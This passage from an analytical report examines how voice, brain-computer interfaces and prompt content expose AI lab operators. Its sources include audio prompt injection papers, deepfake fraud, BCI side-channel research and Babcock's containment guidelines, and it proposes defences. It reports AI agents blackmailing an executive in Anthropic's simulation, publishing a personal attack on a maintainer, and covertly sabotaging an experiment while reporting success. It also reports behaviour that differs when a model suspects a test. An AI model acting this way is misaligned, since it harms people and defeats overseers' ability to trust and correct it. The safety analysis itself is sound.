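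Voices also reveal mood and sometimes health. *Toward clinical integration of generative AI in mental health*, a review, describes software that estimates a speaker's emotional state from features such as loudness, pauses and the timing of turns, though it makes mistakes in noisy conditions and with unfamiliar conversation styles. A cough or slurred speech is noticeable without special software. A system trying to influence an operator could time its attempts based on signs of fatigue or doubt. Personal details added little to persuasion in the text experiments, but those models could not hear how someone reacted.

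People also tend to use more words when they speak than when they type. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), spoken debates had more messages than typed ones and, on one measure, 263 more words. An operator who explains a problem aloud may mention a client or an unreleased project that she would have left out of a written prompt.

An open microphone can record a user's colleagues without their knowledge. If they work on a project she isn't cleared for, the system may receive information that she doesn't know and so could not have typed.

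### Commands hidden in sound

A model that takes in audio can respond to patterns in a recording that people do not notice. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes an attack that adds a signal to ordinary speech and room noise. The signal sounds harmless to a person but conveys an instruction to the model. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) examines similar attacks on other audio models. These attacks are a form of prompt injection, and they could come from a video playing in the office or a recording that an operator has asked the model to summarise.

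The harm a hidden command can do depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a voice model that can pass actions to the other models and tools a developer connects to it. A sound could therefore trigger an action even if the operator said nothing.

Checks based on transcripts may miss such an attack. OpenAI ran its moderation software on transcripts of what GPT-4o received and produced. If a transcript contains only the words a person would hear, the software has nothing suspicious to find. OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that ordinary problems such as echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions made GPT-4o's safety training less reliable.

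OpenAI had testers try audio disturbances on GPT-Live. The system checks incoming and outgoing content during the conversation and can interrupt a reply or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. These checks help only if they detect the problem before a connected tool acts.

### Fake voices and the Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the company's chief financial officer and other staff. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside his initial suspicion and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with the company. All the money had gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Arup later confirmed the incident in a statement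 to Construction Briefing.

Several familiar people on one call make each other seem genuine, even if the same criminals control all of them. Someone could use this method against an AI laboratory, for example by calling a tester in the voice of her head of security and asking her to give a model more access. An outsider could also imitate the tester to a system that recognises its operators by voice.

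A speech model can copy a user's voice without being asked to, as GPT-4o did in rare cases during testing. OpenAI then allowed only preset voices and added a classifier that stops the output if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

Such restrictions cover one company's product, and fraudsters can use other tools. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports listening experiments that compared cloned voices with recordings of real people. The researchers had expected that clones might sound more human than the real voices. The clones did not, but an impostor only needs to sound real enough to be believed. Recordings of operators therefore need protection, since a stolen one could be used to make a clone.

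### Rules for microphones and synthetic voices

Text is a sensible default for sensitive work because it keeps bystanders' voices and hidden sounds out of the system and gives the operator something to reread. But an operator who is blind or cannot use a keyboard may depend on speech, and the mental-health review suggests that voice interfaces could help people with visual impairments or literacy difficulties. Speech also helps operators whose hands are busy with equipment.

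Testers also have to use speech to find out how a voice model behaves. OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, and in the last phase they used the voice mode in its phone app. For many other tests, the company turned written prompts into synthetic speech, which also keeps testers' own voices out of the system. It warned that synthetic prompts might not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping speech of real use, so some tests still need live speakers.

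Push-to-talk, where the microphone works only while the operator holds a button, is a simple way to reduce accidental recording. The microphone can still pick up a colleague's voice or a hidden command while the button is down. Push-to-talk also loses some of the benefit of a full-duplex system, which relies on continuous sound. If an agent can control the operator's computer, a physical switch is safer than a mute button on the screen.

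Sending transcripts instead of raw audio is safer, provided that the speech recogniser runs on equipment the operator's organisation controls and the operator reads the text before it goes to the model. The model then receives no voice to identify or imitate and no tone that might reveal her mood. If the recogniser picks up a colleague's remark or turns a hidden sound into words, she can see the extra text and delete it. She will probably still want to type code and equations, which are awkward to say aloud.

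A transcript omits the system's tone of voice, so investigators who suspect that a model used its tone to influence someone will need to hear its replies. An organisation can keep recordings of the synthetic voice and delete those of the operator's voice.

The evidence for using a neutral synthetic voice is weaker than one might expect. Pias, Huang and colleagues found that assistant voices with positive or neutral tones were more persuasive in decisions about whether to buy something. The review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* describes a link between pitch and trust that extends to artificial voices, so any voice might affect a listener. In the four-week trial, the neutral voice compared badly with text among heavy users.

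A better reason to restrict the voice is to take tone out of the model's control. If a separate program reads every answer aloud in the same manner, the model chooses the words but cannot convey anything through pitch or emphasis. This may also slightly reduce the model's influence, since Voorveld and colleagues found that a voice agent whose emphasis fitted the content seemed more human and improved attitudes to the brand.

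The strongest case is against approving actions by voice. Voice cloning lets an outsider sound like an authorised person, and speech recognition can mishear a refusal. A more ordinary danger is that people say "yeah" to show they are following, and a system connected to real tools could treat that as consent. A written request that shows the exact action gives the operator time to read it and makes clear what she agreed to. When a caller asks for something sensitive, she should hang up and contact the person the caller claims to be through a number or account she already has.

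An operator who cannot type can still follow this rule. She can log in by a method that does not depend on the sound of her voice, then use the same approval screen with a switch, an eye tracker or dictation software.

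## Brain-computer interfaces as a channel to an AI system

An operator who types or speaks has to put an instruction into words before the system receives it. A brain-computer interface can skip that step, so it may transmit something she had not decided to express, or misread what she meant. Some devices can also send signals into her brain. The few people known to have used a modern AI model through such an interface are patients with paralysis, so anyone assessing the risks to a laboratory's operators has to extrapolate from medical and security research.

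### From brain signal to command

*Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) describes a cycle of five stages. For example, when an operator wants to move a cursor to a file, her intention produces electrical activity in the brain, which electrodes pick up. The device converts the signal into digital data and filters out noise. A decoder, which is software trained on earlier recordings, estimates the movement she intended, and an application carries it out. She sees where the cursor went, and her brain's response starts the cycle again.

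Stimulation runs through the same stages in reverse. An application specifies an effect, software turns it into a pattern of pulses, and the electrodes deliver the pulses to particular neurons.

A device that only reads brain activity is an input channel to the AI system. The system can still influence the operator, but only through what she sees and hears. A device that also stimulates the brain adds an output channel that bypasses her eyes and ears.

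Many wearable BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, where the skull has already weakened the signal. Implants have electrodes in the brain, on its surface, or inside a vein. They record a clearer signal because they sit closer to the neurons, but they require surgery and the user can't take them off. A healthy tester is much more likely to put on a headset than to have an operation, so research on cheap headsets may matter more to laboratories than the better-known work on implants.

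### Who uses BCIs in 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the most publicised implant. People with paralysis use it to control a computer. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI, the kind of trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants and that the implant is still experimental. The implants in the company's current trials read brain activity, but Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists an upcoming study to restore vision, which would require stimulating the brain.

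A research implant at the University of California, Davis, has a longer record of independent use. According to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026), a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, used it daily for two years without researchers present, and he works full time. Paradromics, a Texas company, announced in September that the first person with its implant had spoken to her grandchildren in a live phone call. *Ghost in the Shell to Neuralink* (GoEarlyBirdLab, 2026) names Synchron and Precision Neuroscience as other companies working with paralysed patients. Merge Labs, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is at an earlier stage and hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue.

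One Neuralink participant has given tasks to an AI agent through his implant. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes an October 2026 demonstration in which a man with ALS imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. An agent based on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI business, then took control of the computer and opened YouTube. The agent was a released consumer product, and the task was harmless. Nobody is publicly known to test or run an unreleased frontier model through a BCI, and an operator who can use a keyboard has little reason to try.

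### What a cheap headset can disclose

In 2012, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues tested whether a dishonest app developer could extract private information through a gaming headset that cost a few hundred dollars (*On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*). Makers of such headsets ran app stores, and any app could read the raw EEG signal and choose what to show on the screen. The researchers assumed the developer had no other access.

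The experiment relied on the P300, a peak in the brain's voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something she recognises or is looking for. Twenty-eight computer science students wore a headset that recorded their brain signals while images flashed on a screen for a quarter of a second each. In one test, the screen showed a question about the student's month of birth, then the names of the months in random order. Software ranked the months by how strongly the student's brain had responded to each.

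The best software ranked the correct birth month first for almost 60% of students, compared with about 8% by chance. It was much less successful with other secrets. When students memorised a made-up four-digit PIN, its first guess at the first digit was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Across the tests, the best method reduced uncertainty about the answer by roughly 15% to 40%. For the month of birth, the reduction was 43%, or about 1.5 bits out of 3.6.

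These results come from people, but under favourable conditions. The students sat still, followed instructions and first helped to calibrate the software. In the test that located their homes on a map, they also counted how often their own area lit up, which strengthens the signal. An early version that showed bank logos failed because the students recognised all the banks. The method detects recognition, so it can't pick out a secret from a set of equally familiar things. *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018), a later study of PINs, confirmed that attackers could recover part of a code but showed that recovering all of it was difficult.

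An AI system connected to a headset would have the access to the signal and control of the screen that this attack needs. It might learn, without asking the operator anything, which of several project names she recognises. No experiment has shown a model doing this, but a laboratory can easily prevent it by keeping the raw signal away from the model.

### Inner speech and an imagined password

Implants can pick up words as well as recognition. Most speech implants decode *attempted* speech, in which the user tries to say the words aloud. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford, tested whether the same electrodes also pick up *inner* speech, the words a person only imagines. The study examined four people with paralysis who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements.

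Imagined words produced a weaker version of the brain activity pattern seen for attempted words. Three participants imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, tested with two participants, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

In those tests the participants were trying to communicate. To look for private speech, the researchers asked two of them to count one kind of coloured shape in a grid, without telling them how. The decoded numbers tended to rise during the count, which suggests that the decoder was picking up silent counting. The decoder also produced more words when the participants thought about things like song lyrics than when they tried to clear their minds. For one man, the averages were 22 words and 6 words. Most of this text was gibberish,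 and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. An implant can therefore reveal fragments of unspoken language in some tasks, but nobody has shown that it can transcribe a person's thoughts.

The same brain areas also responded to words that participants heard or read. For one woman, software identified which of seven words she was hearing with 92% accuracy, compared with 80% when she tried to say them. Seven words are far fewer than a conversation uses, but if the method improves, an implant might pick up what an operator hears colleagues say or reads in a document that the AI system is not allowed to see.

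Kunz and colleagues tested two protections. In the first, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This is possible because trying to speak adds a distinct signal, even in a man who could move only his eyes. On recorded data, the retrained decoder ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before, but the researchers had not yet tried it in real time.

The other protection was a password for people who want to communicate by inner speech. The system showed nothing unless the user first imagined "chittychittybangbang", which the researchers chose because it sounds complex and is rarely used. One participant imagined 40 sentences, once with the password and once without, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

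This is a real test of an input restriction on a person, which few of the rules in this field have had, but it is small. Even if the single error was a missed keyword, 40 trials without a false unlocking would be compatible with a false-unlocking rate of up to about 7%. At a rate of 1%, someone who imagines 300 sentences in a working day would have three of them leak.

The keyword also works more like a smart speaker's wake word than a password. The decoder has to process everything the user imagines in order to detect it, so the lock limits what the decoder passes on, not what the implant collects. An attacker who controls the decoder can bypass the lock. An AI system might also unlock the decoder by displaying the keyword, since reading or hearing a word produces a pattern like the one for imagining it. The study did not test this, but a laboratory that used such a lock should keep the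 keyword secret from the AI system.

Neuralink's "Hey Neuralink" phrase seems to serve a similar purpose, but the company has not published accuracy figures for it. Myle noted in September that peer-reviewed results from the company's speech trial were still pending (*Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*).

### Stimulation, surgery and dependence

Stimulation can change how people feel, since doctors use it to treat some mental illnesses. It can also affect judgement. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2007 that Parkinson's patients with a deep brain stimulator switched on sped up on difficult choices, when people normally slow down. An operator with the same side effect might approve an agent's request too quickly without feeling any different. However, doctors had implanted the electrodes to treat the disease, and nobody was trying to influence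 what the patients chose. There is no evidence that stimulation can give a person a particular belief, such as that a command is safe to run.

The evidence about deliberate attacks comes from simulation. In *Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2021), López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and Martínez Pérez modelled eight attacks on an artificial neural network that represented part of a mouse's visual cortex. One overstimulated many neurons at once, another silenced a chosen group, and a third replayed a recorded pattern of activity. Silencing a group and attacking neurons at random disrupted the network most in the short term. The researchers assumed the attacker could already stimulate or silence the neurons. No person or animal took part, so the results don't show how a victim would feel or behave.

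The simulation suggests that crude disruption would be the easiest attack, because it requires almost no knowledge of the brain. Replaying a neural pattern requires recording equipment and an understanding of what the pattern does. Attackers will therefore probably be able to injure or confuse an operator long before they can use an electrode to persuade one.

Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) analysed how someone might get that kind of access to a modern implant in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Their analysis is a threat model, a structured list of possible attacks and their consequences, and did not involve an experiment. They conclude that attackers are more likely to get in over a network than through physical contact with the device. An attacker could install a malicious software update, intercept data or change settings without permission, which could, for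 example, cause unwanted movement or add words to synthetic speech. They cite a 2020 survey that found no encryption in seven leading designs, some of which may have changed since.

Schroder and colleagues modelled an average patient, whose most likely attackers are unskilled opportunists. They expect prominent people to face more targeted attacks. An operator with access to an unreleased AI model belongs with the prominent people, so a laboratory should treat the published assessment as a minimum estimate of the operator's risk.

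Implants can also do harm without an attacker. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026), a review of human studies, covers wound and neurological complications from surgery, effects of stimulation, and the loss of functions that participants have come to depend on. The groups studied are small and sometimes overlap, and Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

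Dependence on an implant creates a security problem that phones and headsets do not. A laboratory can ask someone to leave her phone outside a secure room, but not her implant. If she speaks through the device, switching it off leaves her unable to object or call for help. She will still have it after she leaves the job, and if an attacker disables it, repairing it may take another operation.

### Working out what the operator meant

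People often think of an action and then decide against it. At a keyboard, an operator can type an instruction, reread it and delete it before the system receives anything. If a decoder sends an operator's inner speech to the system, a sentence she was only considering, such as "delete the old logs", could arrive as a command.

Trying to speak is better evidence of intention than imagining the words. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* noted that attempted speech activates the brain's programs for moving the mouth and throat, and predicted that imagined speech would do so only weakly. Kunz and colleagues found more overlap than that, since a decoder trained only on attempted speech could partly decode imagined speech. Attempted speech still produces a signal that distinguishes it from imagined speech, but a decoder must be trained to use it.

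The decoder also makes guesses. In the Stanford study, one program estimated speech sounds from brain activity, and a language model then chose the most likely sequence of words. When the signal is weak, the language model has more influence on the result and can replace an unusual sentence that the user meant with a plausible one. A reader then has no reason to suspect an error.

Even small error rates matter for instructions. If errors were independent, a decoder that gets 1% of words wrong would garble about 10% of ten-word instructions. At a 26% error rate, only about 5% would be decoded correctly. In conversation, a listener can ask what the speaker meant, but an agent may already have acted on the wrong word.

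AI can also fill in movements. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, paired an EEG cap with an AI co-pilot that used camera images of the task to infer what the user was trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports tests with four people, one of whom was paralysed. The paralysed participant used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions in about six and a half minutes with the co-pilot, but could not finish without it. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports a 93% success rate for him with the co-pilot, and in a separate cursor task the co-pilot made him 3.9 times as fast at reaching targets.

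The AI co-pilot greatly helps someone who can't move a block any other way. The experimenters could check whether it had guessed correctly because they had told the participants where the blocks and the cursor should go. But in ordinary use, only the user knows what she wanted. The more the AI contributes, the less a completed action shows about her intention. She may also accept a result that is close enough because correcting it is tiring.

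Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, used Grok to draft replies on X. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* relayed a concern from *MIT Technology Review* that this blurs the line between what he means and what the chatbot suggests. In a laboratory, the same blurring would make any record of who authorised an action less reliable. If the model under test also helped decode the operator's brain signals, it would partly determine the instructions it received.

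### The argument for merging with AI

Musk has long argued that people risk being left behind by AI and that a fast connection between brain and computer could help them keep up. He sees the body as the bottleneck, because people type and speak far more slowly than machines exchange data. Vance's *The Merge* takes its title from the Silicon Valley name for the result Musk hopes for, in which human and artificial intelligence become one.

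The case for brain-computer interfaces is already strong for people with paralysis, who may otherwise have to control a computer with a stick held in the mouth. A faster connection could also help an operator intervene. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a paralysed man in California used his implant to remotely drive a Ford around a closed test course in Michigan. The final version of the system, which he used to drive through a simulated town with traffic, let him bring the vehicle to a full stop with an imagined click. A similar signal might one day let an operator stop an AI agent faster than by reaching for a button.

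However, a device that only reads brain signals doesn't address what slows healthy people down when they try to keep up with AI. An operator can already start hours of agent work with one sentence, but then needs time to read what the agent did and decide whether it was right. Issuing commands faster adds to that work. Kunz and colleagues hope that inner-speech implants will eventually let users communicate at the speed of normal conversation, which healthy people can already do.

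To speed up understanding, a device would have to put information into the brain. The objection that merging with an AI system gives it a wider channel for influencing the operator is strongest for this kind of device. An operator can reread text on a screen, and investigators can read it later. A log of brain stimulation would list electrodes, voltages and times, and nobody today could detect a persuasive message in it. If the AI system chose the stimulation pattern, the operator would have to judge the information with the same brain that the system was altering.

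Musk's supporters can reply that no such device exists and that future ones might come with safeguards. That justifies continued research, but it does not yet justify connecting the people who supervise powerful AI systems to them, because supervisors need to be able to judge a system independently of it.

### Rules for BCI sessions

For testers who can type, the simplest rule is to keep BCIs out of the session unless the BCI is what they are testing. They lose almost nothing, because a keyboard is more accurate and discloses less. Applying the rule to everyone would exclude people who can't work without an implant, so those people need protections that leave the device usable.

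A ban on stimulation during AI sessions would close the output channel that is hardest to inspect, and it would not affect people whose devices only read brain activity. But a person with Parkinson's disease may need her stimulator all day, and someone with a visual implant would need stimulation to see the screen. A more practical rule is that neither the AI system nor any computer it can control may change the stimulation settings. Schroder and colleagues recommend separate logins for viewing data and for changing settings, which would let a clinician keep the login for changing settings off the laboratory's network. With a visual implant, fixed software should translate the picture into pulses the same way every time. The system would then have no more control over the implant than it has over an ordinary monitor, although it could still display images designed to affect the viewer.

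Deliberate unlocking has the best direct evidence of any of these measures, although the real-time test involved only one person. It protects well against accidental disclosure. The lock should close again after each instruction, because an operator who forgets that it is open has no protection. Attempted speech is a safer basis for commands than inner speech for operators who can manage it.

Unlocking shows only that she wanted to say something. To catch decoding errors, she needs to see the decoded instruction and confirm it through a second channel. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy people chose objects by looking at them and triggered the robot's action by imagining a movement. If each channel misfired once in a hundred times and the errors were independent, both would misfire at once in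 one of ten thousand. Two signals from the same implant would not give this protection, because one faulty or compromised decoder could produce both. An eye tracker or a switch works on separate hardware, and many people with severe paralysis can still move their eyes.

Requiring confirmation makes sense for actions that are hard to undo and for any task handed to an agent, because an agent can take hundreds of steps based on one misread sentence. Requiring it for every cursor movement would make a BCI unbearably slow.

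As with speech recognition, the operator's organisation should decode the signals on equipment it controls and send only the confirmed text to the AI system. The language model in the decoder must also be separate from the system under test. The organisation still has to encrypt the link from the implant and protect the recordings, which it may want to keep for retraining the decoder.

Finally, the operator needs a way to disconnect. She can take off a headset. For implants, Schroder and colleagues propose that patients be able to switch the wireless connection on and off from a paired phone. As with a microphone, a physical switch is safer, so the equipment that receives the signal should have one. Someone who can't move will need an assistant to press it. The assistant could thereby cut off her means of speaking, so she should have another way to communicate, such as an eye tracker or a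 letter board, before anyone uses the switch.

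## What operators reveal to the system

Every prompt reveals something about the person who typed it, so an operator can tell a system a good deal about herself even if she keeps her voice and brain signals from it. An agent with access to a company's files can also learn about employees who never use it. This information is sensitive because it can help a system, or an outsider who controls it or reads its logs, choose which employee to influence and how.

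Personal details did little to help the models in the persuasion experiments, but those models had to persuade whoever the researchers paired them with. Anyone trying to steal a system or get it released can choose which employee to target, and would want to know who can approve a command, who works alone at night and who has something to hide. A weak argument or a threat may be enough with the right person.

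At least one agent has already put pressure on a particular person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, rejected an autonomous agent's code change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### Which information counts as sensitive

In most computer security, it is clear which data need protection. Babcock and colleagues point out that it is much less clear when a system may try to escape, because anything the system learns about its obstacles could help it. Their examples include personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the software and hardware the system runs on. A more sophisticated system could also learn psychology from novels.

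Security engineers distrust defences that depend on an attacker's ignorance. Babcock and colleagues reply that researchers control everything a contained system learns from, so they can hide information from it more easily than a company can keep secrets in a product it has already sold. It was reasonable to assume that control in 2017, but a current language model may have learned from the researchers' own papers and posts before they start working with it.

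The guidelines set different measures for light, medium and heavy containment. Under light containment, researchers avoid giving the system sensitive material and use a content filter to catch such material in larger datasets, but the researcher makes the final decision. Under medium containment, the system works in a virtual environment with few clues about the outside world, and researchers prevent it from accumulating information about them between runs. Heavy containment would require a mathematical guarantee that a full description of the virtual world reveals nothing significant about the real one. Babcock and colleagues suspect this may be unachievable.

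They also identified a conflict with *value learning*, another safety project, which aims to design systems that learn what people value and act on it. Such a system needs information about human preferences, which is also useful for manipulating people. Some subset of that information might be enough for value learning but too little for manipulation, though nobody had found one. They expected value learning to weaken secrecy as a defence against social engineering, so developers would need stronger measures of other kinds.

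### The dispute over restricting input

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking Inside the Box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, puts less weight on restricting the input to an *oracle*, an AI system that may only answer questions. It rates limits on the oracle's answers as very useful. Among the other ways to limit what an oracle can learn or plan, it ranks resetting the system after each run first, running it inside nested virtual machines second, and restricting its input last.

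A superintelligent system could deduce a huge amount from any question, and its operators could not measure how much. One way to define how much information a text contains is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate this length, and a superintelligence would estimate it better than people can. When an operator asks about a flaw in a program, the system might work out what her company is building and what worries the company from the way the code is written and her choice of question. She may think she has disclosed only the program, and she would never find out that the system had learned more.

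This is a strong objection to any rule that declares a certain number of words or files safe, but a weaker reason to give up on restricting input. Removing a staff directory from a system's files still removes information, even if nobody can calculate how much remains. The operator also loses very little by leaving out personal details irrelevant to the task, whereas a limit on answers takes away some of what she wanted from the system.

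How much it helps to restrict a system's input depends on how much the system can infer from a small amount of data. Babcock and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligence could learn much of how the world works from very little data. They contrast this with the view of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that learning takes a great deal of gradual observation. If Yudkowsky is right, restricting input would hardly slow a superintelligence. It could still help against the less capable systems that laboratories have now, and researchers can test what those systems infer.

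Even the oracle paper concedes that in "certain closed situations" operators may be able to measure what they give away. It also says that restricting input can help when operators put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers, because oracles that know nothing about one another's goals are less likely to arrive at the same lie.

### Singling out one employee in 4,096

Harmless facts add up quickly. Singling out one person among 4,096 employees takes 12 bits of information, because 2¹² = 4,096. If the staff are spread evenly over four sites, 32 teams, four levels of seniority and eight patterns of working hours, and none of these facts helps to predict another, each fact divides the number of possible people by the number of options for that fact.

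| Fact learned | Options | Bits | Employees who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 4 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Team | 32 | 5 | 32 |
| Seniority | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Working hours | 8 | 3 | 1 |

An operator could disclose all four in one message by complaining about her site's network, naming the team waiting for the result, mentioning that her manager must approve it, and asking for an answer before her shift ends at 2 a.m.

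Real staff are not spread evenly. A fact that is true of a share *p* of the staff gives log₂(1/*p*) bits. If half of them work at headquarters, learning that someone works there gives one bit, while learning that she works at an office of 64 people gives six. If the four sites hold a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the staff, the site gives 1.75 bits on average, compared with two for an even split. An uneven spread therefore reveals slightly less about the average employee but more about people in small offices.

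The facts may also overlap. If each team works at a single site, knowing the team reveals the site, so the total falls to ten bits and four employees still fit. On average, overlap of this kind can only reduce the total, but it can expose an individual whose combination of facts is unusual. Suppose one member of a 128-person team works a night shift, as an eighth of the company does, while the rest of the team works ordinary hours. Her team and hours add up to eight bits when counted separately, but together they identify her, which takes 12 bits. To check a prompt, a laboratory should therefore count the employees who fit the whole combination instead of adding up bits.

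To match the combination of facts to a name, the system also needs a staff list or public profiles, which are often easy to get. A few facts may be enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

### What models infer from writing

In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but the models made the work much cheaper.

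Lermen and colleagues moved from inferring traits to identifying people by name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 67% of them, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, so 67% is likely too high an estimate for a careful operator.

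Two of their other results are relevant to a laboratory. Matching was easier when the pool of candidates was small, as a laboratory's staff is. At the same 90% precision, one method matched 68% of LinkedIn profiles to the right forum account among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. People who wrote more were also easier to match. In a test based on film discussions, the method linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

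By the end of 2026 a model no longer needed web search or a list of candidates to identify a text's author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model must have recognised the writers from their other work. ICML reviewers are mostly AI researchers, as are many of a laboratory's testers.

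The risk is much lower for people who have published little. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it had rated as completely unfamiliar. But a writer does not have to be famous to be identified. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished drafts. *Claude knows who you are* reports that the test also worked on its author, who claims only a very minor online presence. The model even identified the author from their standing instructions for Claude, with a location and some of the most revealing preferences removed.

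### Blackmail in a simulated company

Files can disclose far more than prompts, as a 2025 experiment shows. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models played Alex, an agent that controlled an email account at a fictional company and oversaw the company's messages. In the main version, the prompt told the model to serve American interests. The emails revealed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had different goals.

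No instruction mentioned blackmail, but the researchers wrote the scenario to make it look like the only option. For instance, colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, and the chief executive and the board could not be reached. The researchers ran each of 16 models through the scenario 100 times. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would share the company's priorities.

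| Model | Blackmail with conflicting goal and replacement | Blackmail with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, even though the evidence of the affair was still there. Personal information alone therefore did not cause the blackmail, but it made the blackmail possible. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so instructing a model not to use the information is much less effective than withholding it.

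These percentages do not estimate how often a real agent would blackmail someone. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to provoke misbehaviour in two Claude models, and they placed the important facts close together, which may have drawn attention to the affair. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But the experiment may also have understated the danger. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This comparison is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

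A year later the company reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, explains that training on good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind each choice cut it to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people facing their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

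This is real progress on the behaviour, but a perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic action by Claude.

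Ordinary information about staff, such as who would notice a change, can also help a misbehaving agent, not only scandals. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, who had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI project and read the team's messages. It covertly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and in 12 it raised the possibility that it was being evaluated. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered covertly. In one run, Gemini wrote that cancelling the job would alert two named colleagues, who would probably restart it, so it secretly disabled the experiment and reported success.

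### Role accounts and question templates

The simplest way to hide an operator's identity is a role account, which shows the system a label such as "evaluator 3" instead of her name. The laboratory can keep a separate record of who used the account and when, so investigators can still trace an instruction to a person. The label removes the most direct identifier, but her writing style and the facts she mentions still reach the system.

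Giving an operator a new label every few months helps less than one might expect. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into earlier and later halves, separated by a year, and their method still linked a third of the users at 99% precision. Those users had often commented on their personal interests, and an operator's prompts would probably reveal less. If several people shared one account, its history would be harder to interpret, but each long message would still have a single author.

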